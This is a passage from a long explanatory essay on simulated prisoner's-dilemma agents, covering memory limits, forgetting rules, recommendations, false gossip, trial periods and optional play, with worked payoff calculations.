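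Refusing a defector probably benefits other agents more than the one that refuses, which would also help explain why memories shrank in Cetin and Bingol's evolutionary model. The following calculation is not from the paper and assumes the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, since the paper doesn't state its own. When an agent that cooperates 90 percent of the time plays one that cooperates 10 percent of the time, the cooperator earns 0.41 on average and the defector earns 4.41. If the cooperator refuses, both earn 0, so the defector loses far more, but the cooperator also loses a little.

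The effect of a single refusal on the payoff ratio φ depends on how many cooperators the cooperator's loss is averaged over. A uniform population has 60 cooperators using the same rule, while a mixed one has only 10 for each rule. The table shows how a single refusal changes average payoffs.

| Average payoff of | Uniform population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | −0.038 | −0.038 |
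| Cooperators using the same rule as the refuser | −0.007 | −0.041 |
| Cooperators using other rules | (there are none) | 0 |

In the uniform population, the refusal lowers the cooperators' average payoff much less than the population's, so their payoff ratio rises. In the mixed population, the average of the refuser's group falls by about as much as the population's, so that group's payoff ratio hardly changes. The payoff ratio of the other 50 cooperators rises, although they took no part in the refusal. Agents that forget defectors thus benefit from other agents' refusals while making few of their own.

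This is a form of free-riding, and it fits the ranking of the rules in mixed populations, where the agents most likely to have forgotten whom to refuse did best and those most likely to remember did worst. It also fits another of Turker and Bingol's findings, that the most successful defectors forgot other defectors, since a defector loses points by refusing another defector.

The same reasoning may explain why the ranking changes in uniform populations with very large memories. Agents then recognise most defectors under any rule, so the rules differ mainly in how long agents go on refusing cooperators they have mistaken for defectors. If cooperators cooperate 90 percent of the time, each loses an average payoff of 2.89 when one refuses another. These refusals lower cooperators' average payoff more than the population's, so with memories this large, remembering apparent defectors for longer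 does cooperators more harm than good.

Repeating the experiment with pure cooperators and pure defectors would help separate the two explanations. Agents would not misjudge each other, and a cooperator would earn 0 whether it played a defector or refused. In a mixed population, all cooperators should then earn the same on average, whatever their forgetting rule. In uniform populations, the rule of forgetting cooperators should still do best, as it did in 2014. Free-riding would remove the advantage of remembering defectors, but forgetting them would not make a cooperator better off than other cooperators. It could do so only if refusing lowered the agent's payoff, either because the agent misjudged cooperators or because it would have earned a little from playing defectors.

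Punishment has a similar problem. When some cooperators give up some of their payoff to punish defectors, all cooperators benefit, but those that don't punish keep their full payoff. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) gives this as a reason to expect non-punishing cooperators to replace punishers. Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, call the non-punishers "second-order" freeriders. In their model, punishers exclude freeriders from sharing a common benefit, which can limit second-order freeriding. Exclusion may work better in that model than refusing to play because, unlike refusal, it can leave more for those who remain.

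The free-riding argument also depends on the sucker's payoff S. A pure cooperator gains by refusing a pure defector whenever S is below 0. If the agent cooperates 90 percent of the time and its opponent 10 percent, the agent gains by refusing only when S is below about −0.5, with the other payoffs unchanged. Below that, forgetting a defector lowers the agent's own payoff, and the ranking in mixed populations could change again.

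### Is forgiveness an adaptation?

Turker and Bingol found that when all six rules are equally common, agents that forget defectors earn more. The payoff ratio for each rule depends on the mix of rules. They conclude that forgiveness is an adaptation, but their agents don't reproduce, and no rule becomes more or less common during a simulation.

If agents copied the most successful rule, forgetting defectors would probably spread at first. But as it spread, fewer agents would refuse defectors, and defectors would earn more. If everyone adopted it, cooperators would do worse than if everyone followed the opposite rule, unless memories were very large. Selection could therefore favour a rule that makes cooperation harder to sustain.

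No simulation described here tests this directly. In Cetin and Bingol's evolutionary model, all agents forget cooperators first.

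## Do recommendations make up for a small memory?

Recommendations slightly reduce the memory cooperators need to outscore defectors, but at some memory sizes cooperators do worse with recommendations than without them. Cinar and Bingol found both effects when they took the model in which agents can refuse to play and let agents ask each other about strangers.

### How agents combine recommendations

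When an agent gets an offer to play someone it doesn't remember, it asks every agent it does remember, including those it considers defectors. Each one that remembers the stranger replies with its estimate, *t* = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *c* cooperations in *n* remembered games. The agent accepts if its combined estimate is above one half, or if nobody replies.

Optimists use the highest estimate they receive, pessimists use the lowest, and realists use the mean. A control group never asks for recommendations and agrees to play with every stranger.

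Suppose one adviser remembers the stranger cooperating in nine of ten games, and another remembers a single game, in which the stranger defected. Their estimates are 10/12 (0.83) and 1/3 (0.33). The table shows what each type of agent does with these two advisers, and what it does if a third adviser also remembers a single defection.

| | Reports of 0.83 and 0.33 | Reports of 0.83, 0.33 and 0.33 |
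|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.83, accepts | 0.83, accepts |
| Pessimist | 0.33, refuses | 0.33, refuses |
| Realist | 0.58, accepts | 0.50, refuses |

If advisers instead reported the share of games in which the stranger cooperated, the two reports would be 0.9 and 0. Their mean would be 0.45, so the realist would refuse to play.

With three advisers, the realist refuses a stranger that cooperated in nine of the twelve remembered games, because a report based on one game counts as much as a report based on ten. In Görkem and Bingol's later model, advisers pass on their counts, and the agent adds them up before calculating *t*. In this example that gives 10/14, or 0.71, and the agent accepts.

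### When do cooperators pull ahead?

Cinar and Bingol's simulations had 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, with the usual cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and τ = 30. The results are averages of 50 runs. All the cooperators in each simulation were of the same type, and defectors never asked for recommendations. Every agent forgot apparent cooperators first.

| Type of cooperator | Memory ratio at which cooperators overtake defectors | Results with larger memories |
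|---|---|---|
| Realist | about 0.25 | Level off at about 0.45 |
| Pessimist | about 0.25 | Level off at about 0.45 |
| Never asks | about 0.30 | Mostly keep improving |
| Optimist | about 0.35 | Keep improving until close to 1 |

In a population of 100, asking therefore saves realists and pessimists about five memory slots and costs optimists about five. Realists did best overall.

Asking for recommendations lets a cooperator refuse a defector it has never played or has forgotten. These refusals also save memory, because agents add an entry only after playing a game.

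Realists seem to rely heavily on recommendations. Each run includes about 75,000 offers between a cooperator and a defector. When memories were large, realists acted on recommendations about 65,000 times per run and were almost always right, so most of these decisions were probably refusals of defectors. Their memories stopped filling up completely at about 55 slots, enough for the 49 other cooperators and about six defectors. Realists apparently used recommendations to deal with the remaining defectors.

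Pessimists acted on recommendations about 95,000 times per run, and slightly more than a fifth of these decisions were wrong. Nearly all the mistakes were refusals to play with cooperators. These refusals made up about a quarter of all pessimists' decisions about other cooperators. Pessimists can't easily correct such a mistake because a refusal leaves no entry in memory, so they ask for recommendations again the next time they meet the same agent.

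### Why asking can backfire

At memory ratios of roughly 0.15 to 0.25, the payoff ratio fell for optimists, pessimists and realists alike, and all three did worse than cooperators that never asked. The cause is a combination of recommendations and the forgetting rule:

1. Under this forgetting rule, an agent with 20 slots soon remembers almost only apparent defectors, some of which are misjudged cooperators.
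2. A cooperator gets an offer to play another cooperator that it doesn't remember, and asks for recommendations.
3. Agents that had good experiences with this cooperator have mostly forgotten it, so they can't reply. Those that still remember it mostly do so because it defected against them.
4. Nearly all the replies are therefore negative. Even the highest estimate is usually below one half, so optimists refuse too.
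5. The two cooperators lose a game that would have earned each of them 2.89 points on average. Defectors don't ask, so they go on accepting strangers.

This doesn't happen with very small memories because agents then get few replies. An agent with 5 slots asks five others, each of which remembers five of the 100 agents, so it gets an average of about 0.25 replies about a given stranger and usually accepts. With 20 slots, it gets about four. (This ignores the fact that agents are more likely to remember defectors.)

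Once the memory ratio exceeds about 0.25, agents have room in memory for some apparent cooperators, and good reports begin to circulate. Realists and pessimists recover first, probably because they refuse more defectors on advice and don't use memory on them. Optimists accept a partner on a single good report, and some defectors have one because they occasionally cooperate. Optimists therefore play more defectors, who take up their memory, and their wrongful refusals of cooperators begin to decline only at a ratio of about 0.4.

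Cinar and Bingol found the same fall in payoffs with 10, 100 and 200 offers per pair, so stopping the simulation too early doesn't explain it. The fall disappears when agents have a trial period, in which they play several games before judging an opponent. If the explanation is right, random forgetting should also reduce the fall, because agents would keep good records as often as bad ones.

Forgetting cooperators does little harm to an agent that relies on its own memory, but it leaves the agent unable to report those good experiences when it advises others. Agents asking for advice could partly correct for this by treating silence as weak evidence that a stranger cooperates, but in this model they ignore advisers that don't reply.

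### How much depends on the defectors?

The defectors in these simulations give up a lot of points by refusing to play each other. Two defectors that each cooperate 10 percent of the time earn an average of 1.29 points each per game. A defector would earn about 1,900 points from other defectors over a run if it accepted all their offers and they accepted all of its offers. A cooperator can expect to earn at most about 4,250 from other cooperators. Cinar and Bingol acknowledge that a realistic defector would always play. If defectors always played, cooperators would need more memory to overtake them than the table above suggests.

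Defectors have no reason to ask for recommendations. Their payoffs are never negative, so advice could only make them turn down games that would have earned them something.

The assumption that defectors give honest recommendations matters more. At a memory ratio of 0.2, most of the agents a cooperator asks are ones it considers defectors, and in Görkem and Bingol's simulations about 13 of the 20 really were. Defectors in those simulations have no memory and so can't give advice, but in Cinar and Bingol's model they can.

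A single liar can make an optimist accept a defector by praising it, or make a pessimist refuse a cooperator by criticising it. Realists are harder to fool. If every honest adviser remembers one defection and reports 1/3, while liars report close to 1, more than a quarter of the reports must be lies before a realist accepts. With 13 defectors among 20 advisers, lies could easily exceed that share. Adding up counts could make lying even easier, because a liar could claim to have played hundreds of games.

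### Who gains from a false report?

Almost all models of reputation also assume that gossip is honest, as Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021) note in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*. In image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998, players rarely meet the same partner twice, and they help those with a good reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that only a player's own action counts, so cooperation earns a good report and defection a bad one. A player that defects against a known defector therefore damages its own reputation. Refusing to play avoids this problem because a cancelled game doesn't change anyone's record, but both image scoring and refusal depend on accurate reports.

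Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021) show in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* that whether a reporter benefits from honesty depends on its stake in the other two agents. The stake is positive if the reporter benefits when the other agent does well, and negative if it benefits when the other agent does badly. The reporter multiplies each agent's payoff by its stake in that agent, adds the results, and chooses the report that gives the higher total.

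Wu and colleagues' rule is easy to apply to refusal, although they didn't study it. Suppose a pure cooperator asks about a stranger and believes the answer. With the usual payoffs, one game gives the following results.

| The stranger is | After an honest report | After a false report | Honesty pays if the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pure defector | Both earn 0 | The cooperator earns 0, the defector 5 | benefits when the defector does badly |
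| A pure cooperator | Both earn 3 | Both earn 0 | has a positive combined stake in the two |

An agent with no stake in either the agent asking for a recommendation or the one being described has no reason to tell the truth or to lie. An agent that benefits when others do badly, perhaps because agents compete for places in the next generation, should describe everyone as a defector, and so lie only about cooperators.

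Agents in Cinar and Bingol's model neither gain nor lose by replying, which leaves open why they would report anything. Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, argue that gossipers benefit because others cooperate with them to protect their own reputations. In their simulations, strategies evolved, and cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. According to CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, about 90 percent of agents ended up gossiping and 78 percent cooperating. About 18 percent were "opportunists", which cooperate only with gossipers. When gossip spread information but gave players no reason to treat gossipers better, gossiping did not become common.

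This explains why agents might share information, but not why the information would be true. Dana Nau, a co-author, told the University of Maryland that gossip can be very useful "assuming the information is honest".

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) dropped that assumption. Players in its model ask each other about third parties and adopt whatever opinion they hear. A player can report honestly, always give good reports, always give bad reports, or always report the opposite of what it believes. At the start, 80 percent of players were honest and at least 80 percent cooperated only with players in good standing. Selection then acted on both behaviour and honesty. The simulations covered four norms for judging players and benefits of up to five times the cost of cooperating.

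| Norm | What earns a good reputation | Runs in which cooperation survived, out of 1,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Cooperating with anyone | 2 |
| Stern judging | Cooperating with good players and defecting against bad ones | 0 |
| Simple standing | Anything except defecting against a good player | 96 |
| Shunning | Only cooperating with a good player | 89 |

Cooperation survived for 10,000 generations in fewer than 3 percent of all runs. Starting with 90 percent honest and cooperative players barely helped. Lying neither helped nor hurt players, so liars could become common by chance. When they did, reputations became unreliable and defectors took over.

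Random errors do less harm than systematic lies, because more communication can correct them. *Mechanistic model shows how much gossip is needed to foster social cooperation* (2024) describes a model by Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues in which noisier gossip has to go on longer to stabilise cooperation. More gossip can spread systematic lies, however, because honest players repeat what they have heard.

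### Can agents filter out false reports?

Számadó and colleagues' players believe everyone equally. Players can do better by considering who gave the report. In *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, Nakamaru and Kawata (2004) simulated random pairs playing a single prisoner's dilemma, with 39 strategies for playing, starting rumours and spreading them. Cooperators that warned others about defectors could usually resist defectors that falsely described themselves as cooperative, but not when true rumours were rare and false ones spread quickly. Cooperators that passed on rumours only from players that had cooperated with them could resist the liars even then, while cooperators that relied only on their own experience could not.

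If this were applied to Cinar and Bingol's model, agents would ask only the cooperators they remember. But an agent with a small memory that forgets cooperators first would have almost nobody to ask. It would need to set aside some slots for trusted advisers, which would leave fewer for remembering defectors.

An agent can also track how reliable each adviser is. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for this as Cinar and Bingol use for cooperation. If *v* of an adviser's reports proved true and *f* proved false, its reliability is (*v* + 2)/(*v* + *f* + 3), so a new adviser starts at 2/3. An adviser can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. With one true report for every two false ones, its score levels off at about 1/3 rather than falling toward zero. The paper proposes making each false report lower the score by more than a true one raises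 it.

Relying on recommendations requires a way to check them, which is difficult when agents can refuse to play. An agent that believes false praise will probably find out when it plays the defector, but one that believes false criticism refuses the game that could have disproved it. Agents could check some negative reports by occasionally playing anyway. With a sucker's payoff of 0, a pure cooperator would lose nothing by doing this, though it would give defectors more games.

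Comparing many reports may also help. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with agents run by language models. One agent in each pair chose whether to help the other, which then posted a public message about it. The agents couldn't refuse a partner, but they could withhold help. When two added agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized the rest, the regular agents still earned more than those two with most of the models tested. The more capable agents checked reports against each other and against their own experience. But an agent that can't read every message, and can only ask the 20 others it remembers, might get just a few replies to compare.

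### False reports and the choice of partner

False reports do less damage if agents use them to choose partners. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma, 2022) compares three kinds of gossip. Honest gossipers report what their last partner did, self-serving gossipers always say that partner defected, and venting gossipers report real defections but never mention cooperation. Agents become more likely to cooperate with those they hear good things about and less likely to with those they hear bad things about.

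When the simulation paired agents at random, both self-serving and venting gossip reduced cooperation compared with no gossip. Venting gossip is entirely true, so it does harm only by leaving out good news. Cinar and Bingol's advisers cause much the same problem when they forget cooperators. Honest gossip made no difference when agents initially cooperated about half the time. It raised cooperation in groups that were mostly cooperative and lowered it in groups that weren't.

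When agents could choose their partners, cooperation rose from 15–25 percent to 85–90 percent, and the kind of gossip mattered much less. Agents that cooperated with each other tended to choose each other again, which gave them more good first-hand experiences. Self-serving gossip may also do less harm here because agents choose partners by comparing them. If gossipers criticise everyone, the ranking may change little.

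Partner choice may also affect honesty. In an experiment reported in *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) found that people cooperated more and gossiped more honestly when partner choice was possible, and that cooperators sent more honest messages than others.

But choosing partners doesn't always protect cooperators if information spreads unevenly. Majewski and Giardini (2025), in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, simulated 16 to 36 agents connected by real networks of friendship and dislike. In each game, one agent could send resources to another, which received three times as much and could return some of it. Agents passed gossip to only some of their neighbours, depending on how they felt about the listener and the agent discussed, but they did not invent reports. Compared with a version in which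 everyone knew everyone's record, cooperators found it harder to identify defectors, and the population gained more resources, but defectors were more likely to come out ahead. Large payoff gaps between cooperators and defectors could remain even when agents could replace the partner they had the worst experience with by the one they had heard the best reports about.

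## How soon should an agent write off a partner?

In Cinar and Bingol's model, agents write off any partner that defects in their first game together. Because cooperators sometimes defect, this rule ends many partnerships between cooperators that would have benefited both. Görkem and Bingol changed the model so that cooperators could be more patient. In one of their settings, cooperators went from earning far less than defectors to earning more as a result.

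### The threshold and the trial period

A cooperator's patience depends on its acceptance threshold θ and trial period *k*. After playing *k* games with a partner, the agent accepts that partner only if its estimate *t* for them exceeds θ. Görkem and Bingol call θ the optimism threshold and *k* the tolerance. Cinar and Bingol's rule corresponds to θ = 0.5 and *k* = 1.

Suppose a partner defects in the first game but would cooperate in the next two. With θ = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the agent stops playing after the first game, because *t* is 1/3, which is below θ. It never sees the partner cooperate. With the same θ and *k* = 3, the agent sees all three moves and keeps playing, because *t* is then 3/5. With θ = 0.3 and *k* = 1, it also keeps playing after the first game, because 1/3 is above 0.3.

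Lowering the threshold changes the agent's decisions only at certain values, because a few games can produce only a few different estimates. A partner that has only defected has an estimate of 1/3 after one game, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three. An agent with a threshold of 0.4 therefore refuses a partner that defects in the first game, just as it would with a threshold of 0.5. With any threshold from 1/4 up to just under 1/3, the agent keeps playing after one defection at the start but not after two. At 0.1, a partner would have to defect eight times in a row before the agent refused it.

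Defectors in this model accept every game and keep no memory, so all refusals come from cooperators. Cooperators can't reduce what defectors earn from each other, and they have to exceed those earnings mostly through games with other cooperators. They therefore lose a lot when they refuse one another.

### Adding up other agents' counts

Görkem and Bingol's cooperators add up their advisers' counts instead of comparing separate estimates. This reduces the influence of bad first games, because an adviser that wrote off a partner after one defection adds only one game to the total, while an adviser that trusts the same partner adds many.

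A low threshold is also safer if the agent adds up its advisers' counts instead of averaging their estimates. If five advisers each remember one defection, their average estimate is 1/3, which passes a threshold of 0.3. The average would still be 1/3 with fifty such advisers. Adding up the five advisers' counts gives *t* = 1/7, so the agent refuses to play.

The trial period doesn't protect a stranger from a bad report. If the only adviser that replies remembers one defection, *t* is 1/3, and an agent with θ = 0.5 refuses straight away, even if it allows three trial games to partners it has already met. An agent with θ = 0.3 accepts, so a low threshold can prevent some mistakes that a long trial can't. If a second adviser also reports a single defection, *t* falls to 1/4 and this agent refuses too.

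Agents in this model ask only about partners they don't remember, so they never compare their own experience with anyone else's. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) studies what players should do when the two conflict. Its players see how others in their small neighbourhood behave, and each player also has a public reputation. The strategies that produced the most cooperation ignored whichever information was unfavourable, and ignoring bad behaviour within the neighbourhood tended to matter more than ignoring a bad reputation.

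Those players withhold help instead of refusing games, and they all agree on everyone's reputation, so the result may not carry over directly. But it suggests that agents in Görkem and Bingol's model could ask others about partners they have already written off, and accept them again if the reports are good. That would correct some misjudgements without first risking another game.

### Why mistakes about cooperators last

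According to Görkem and Bingol, patience is valuable because an agent can discover one kind of mistake but not the other. An agent that mistakes a defector for a cooperator keeps playing with it and soon finds out, but one that mistakes a cooperator for a defector stops playing with it, so the cooperator has no chance to show that it cooperates.

The same asymmetry affects learning in general, and researchers call it the hot stove effect. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) showed that learners who repeat whatever has gone well become biased against options that at first look worse than they are.

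This bias can arise even when a learner only reduces its contact with a source instead of avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a learner that observes two payoffs from a source whose true average is zero. If the average of those two is positive, it observes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The overall average is then negative about 59 percent of the time, because one more payoff does little to offset a negative start.

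Better statistics don't fully solve the problem, because the fault is in the decision to stop playing. The formula for *t* is itself a Bayesian estimate, for an agent that initially considers every cooperation probability equally likely. Denrell proved that Bayesian learners, who give each observation its proper weight, have no bias on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners still end up with an estimate that is too low if a good start leads them to observe more.

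People seem to make the same mistake. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of other people and asked whether they would trust each one in an economic game. Participants underestimated how trustworthy these people were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. They underestimated less if they learned how everyone would have behaved, including the people they hadn't trusted.

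Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt more slowly or recall the past less reliably. A trial period slows an agent's judgement, and forgetting defectors is a form of unreliable recall that gives them a second chance. With either remedy, the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad, so a cooperator plays more games with defectors.

### How much does patience help?

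Görkem and Bingol found that, at a memory ratio of 0.2, raising *k* from 1 to 3 increased the payoff ratio φ from 0.56 to 1.13. If half the population are cooperators, this means their earnings rose from 39 percent to 130 percent of what defectors earned.

Wrongful refusals between cooperators fell from about 35,000 to 6,200. With 50 cooperators and 30 offers per pair, cooperators make about 73,500 decisions about one another in a run, so the share that were wrongful refusals would have fallen from nearly half to less than a tenth.

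A threshold near 0.3 did best in most settings. The exception was random forgetting with a small memory, where 0.5 did better. This may be because agents that forget at random already give misjudged cooperators another chance, so a lower threshold adds little. A lower threshold also lets defectors play more games each time an agent forgets them and meets them again.

Patience can go too far. Lengthening the trial while also lowering the threshold a lot made cooperators worse off.

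### How often does an agent bar a cooperator by accident?

A simplified calculation, not from the paper, shows how the two settings interact. It assumes that agents never forget anyone and never use recommendations, and that cooperators defect 10 percent of the time.

With θ = 0.5, an agent refuses a partner once the partner has defected at least as often as it has cooperated. Each game raises a cooperator's lead (its cooperations minus its defections) by one with probability 0.9 and lowers it by one with probability 0.1. By a standard result about random walks, a lead of one eventually falls to zero with probability 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A lead of two falls to zero with probability (1/9)², and a lead of three with probability (1/9)³.

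- With *k* = 1, the agent bars the cooperator if it defects in the first game or later loses its lead. The probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20 percent.
- With *k* = 2, the cooperator fails the trial unless it cooperates twice, since one cooperation in two games gives *t* = 0.5, which is not above the threshold. The probability is 0.19 + 0.81 × 1/81, which is again 20 percent.
- With *k* = 3, the cooperator can defect once and still pass. The probability is 0.028 + 0.243 × 1/9 + 0.729 × 1/729, or 5.6 percent.

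With θ = 0.3 and *k* = 1, the main danger is defecting in both of the first two games, which has a probability of 1 percent. Later refusals add almost nothing to the risk.

The table compares these risks with the downside of patience, measured by the average number of games an agent plays with a defector that cooperates 10 percent of the time. The last column combines the two for a population of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, with 30 offers per pair and the usual payoffs.

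| θ | *k* | Chance of eventually barring a given cooperator | Games with a defector before refusing it | Payoff ratio φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 1.1 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.6% | 3.0 | 1.21 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.0% | 2.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.1% | 3.9 | 1.22 |

Either member of a pair can end the partnership, so if each has a 20 percent chance of doing so, 36 percent of pairs of cooperators eventually stop playing. With θ = 0.3 and *k* = 1, only about 2 percent do.

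A lower threshold works better here than a longer trial. An agent with θ = 0.3 and *k* = 1 plays about as many games with each defector as one with θ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, but it is much less likely to bar a cooperator. It gives up on most defectors after two games and plays longer with partners that have cooperated at least once.

The calculation also suggests why combining the two can backfire. At θ = 0.3, extending the trial from one game to three can prevent only the remaining 1 percent of mistakes, but it gives each defector about one more game with every cooperator, so the payoff ratio falls slightly. A threshold close to a defector's true cooperation rate of 0.1 would lower the ratio more, because some defectors would stay above the threshold for a long time.

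In the calculation, a second trial game only helps defectors, but Görkem and Bingol report that cooperators in their simulations already gain from *k* = 2. Recommendations might account for the difference. After a two-game trial, a cooperator that has defected once usually leaves a record of one cooperation in two games, which does less damage to the combined counts than a record of no cooperations in one game.

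The calculated payoff ratio for θ = 0.5 and *k* = 1 is about twice the 0.56 that Görkem and Bingol found with *k* = 1 at a memory ratio of 0.2. Limited memory and bad reports therefore probably do much more harm than misjudgements that happen only once per pair. Patience also helps an agent that forgets cooperators first, because it has to judge the same ones repeatedly. Over seven new starts, a cooperator has a 52 percent chance of failing at least once. That chance falls to 18 percent if *k* is 3, or to about 7 percent if the threshold is 0.3 instead.

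### Patience under selection

Görkem and Bingol's agents don't reproduce or copy each other, so their results don't show whether patient agents would spread. Models of reputation provide some evidence on this question, although their players respond to a bad record by withholding help and can't refuse to play.

*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) models players who observe several of another player's past actions before judging that player. A strict player requires every observed action to be good, while a tolerant one accepts some bad actions. Strict players that made several observations did worse against unconditional cooperators and defectors than players that made only one, because more observations mean more chances to see a lapse. If a player lapses 10 percent of the time, an observer who sees one action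 has a 10 percent chance of condemning it, and a strict observer who sees two has a 19 percent chance. The chance falls to 1 percent if the observer sees two actions and accepts one lapse. A two-game trial with θ = 0.5 has the same weakness as two strict observations.

The tolerant version, which Michel-Mata and colleagues call "look twice, forgive once", could resist invasion by both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. With a benefit five times the cost and error rates of 2 percent, more than 99.8 percent of interactions were then cooperative. Players evolved to forgive more when errors were common or the cost of cooperating was low.

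When the number of observations could evolve too, populations usually settled on the smallest available number above one, even though observing was free. Players that observed more judged more accurately, but they also gave good reputations more readily, so players that observed less could sometimes defect against them and keep their own good reputations. In Görkem and Bingol's model, a defector gets 4.41 points on average from a trial game, so selection might favour short trials even more strongly there.

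Whether a strict threshold is harmful also depends on how players judge each action. In *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno, 2020), players on a grid help a neighbour only if its score over several remembered actions is above a threshold, and they tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Raising the threshold reduced cooperation under most of the four norms tested, but increased it under simple standing, the most lenient of the four. A strict threshold may help there because players using that norm already excuse most of the defections that a patient player would overlook.

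## Does selection favour larger memories?

In Cetin and Bingol's evolutionary model, agents inherit both their memory size and their tendency to defect. Selection favours larger memories only if refusing a game gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. Otherwise, memories shrink and defectors take over. Simpler models without memory help explain why the payoff from refusing matters.

### What is declining worth?

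In the optional prisoner's dilemma, a player can cooperate, defect or abstain. If either player abstains, both get a fixed payoff between P and R. Suppose this payoff is 2, and T, R, P and S have their usual values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a population of defectors everyone earns 1 per game, so a player that abstains does better and others copy it. Once everyone abstains, two cooperators that meet earn 3 each instead of 2, so cooperators can spread. In a population of cooperators, a defector earns 5, so defectors spread and the cycle starts again. *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues, 2018) compares this to rock-paper-scissors and points out that the cycle sustains defection as well as cooperation.

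The cycle doesn't always continue, however. Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, found that if a large population plays in random pairs, everyone ends up abstaining, whatever the starting mix. Cooperators and defectors earn the same against an abstainer, but defectors earn more against anyone else, so the share of cooperators among those who play keeps falling. With the payoffs above, cooperators outscore abstainers only while they make up more than two thirds of those who play, and defectors outscore abstainers only while that share is above a quarter. Below a quarter, abstainers outscore both. Cooperation can restart only if at least two cooperators appear, because a single one has nobody to cooperate with.

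Larger groups can keep the cycle going. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) models players who may contribute 1 to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and divides it equally among the participants. If *r* is 3 and five players take part, each contribution returns only 0.6 to its contributor, so players earn more by defecting. When most players abstain, groups are small. In a group of two, each contribution returns 1.5 to its contributor, so players earn more by cooperating, and cooperators can increase again before defectors return.

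Under the usual selection rule, this cycle continues indefinitely if *r* is above 2. Players need no memory for it and can't recognise defectors. But over time, all three types earn on average only the payoff for abstaining, so the population is no better off than if nobody had ever been able to play. Szabó and Hauert found that when pairs of neighbours played on a square grid, all three types could coexist and the average payoff was higher than the payoff for abstaining.

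Other models suggest that the cycle may matter less than it seems to. *Freedom of choice disrupts cyclic dominance but maintains cooperation* (2024) reports that cooperation can flourish even when the cycle is weak. The benefit of abstaining also depends on how players change strategy. According to *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma* (2019), this benefit can disappear if players update their strategies fully rationally, but letting them move around restores it.

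The option to decline play can benefit people even when they don't know whom to avoid. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, argued that if people who intend to cooperate are more willing to play, they will meet each other more often. In their experiments, total earnings and cooperators' relative earnings were both higher when people could choose whether to play. Participants were no good at spotting defectors, and the gains came from cooperators' greater willingness to play. Cetin and Bingol's agents can't benefit this way because they all accept strangers.

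### Opting out instead of remembering more

Players who can opt out of a round and rejoin later can also use opting out as a punishment. Batali and Kitcher compared optional and compulsory games in 1995, but with only a few strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) allowed every deterministic strategy that responds to the numbers of players who cooperated and defected in the previous round.

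Their main simulations had 100 players who met in groups of three. Contributions were multiplied by 1.4, players who opted out received 0.1, and players made occasional errors. Although everyone defected at the start, the cooperation rate rose to about 94 percent. It stayed low when players couldn't opt out, or when they could but played only once.

In one of the most successful kinds of strategy, players cooperate as long as everyone does. If one player defects, all defect in the next round, opt out in the round after that, and then cooperate again. The defector earns 0.93 in the round it defects, 0 in the next and 0.1 in the third, a total of 1.03. By cooperating throughout, it would have earned 0.4 in each round, or 1.2 in total.

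Without the round of opting out, the punishment would be too weak, because a defector would earn 0.93 over two rounds, compared with 0.8 for cooperating. Players who can't opt out could instead defect for two rounds in a row, but they would need to remember two rounds to know when to stop. Players who can opt out need to remember only the last round, because they respond differently to "everyone defected" and "everyone opted out". Chen and colleagues conclude that having more actions available can partly replace a longer memory.

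In this example, the punishment deters defection only if the payoff for opting out is below about 0.27, because a higher payoff would make the third round too mild a punishment. Cooperation in the simulations also declined when this payoff was too high, as players preferred the safe payoff. Cooperation remained high even when up to 90 percent of attempts to opt out failed.

Research led by Hitoshi Yamamoto, which Phys.org covered in *The Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), found that players may not need to defect at all. The team simulated about 20,000 competing strategies and identified one that could establish mutual cooperation by escaping after the partner defects and cooperating after the partner escapes.

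These strategies need only a short memory length, but they assume that players stay together for many rounds.

### What does an agent gain from its own memory?

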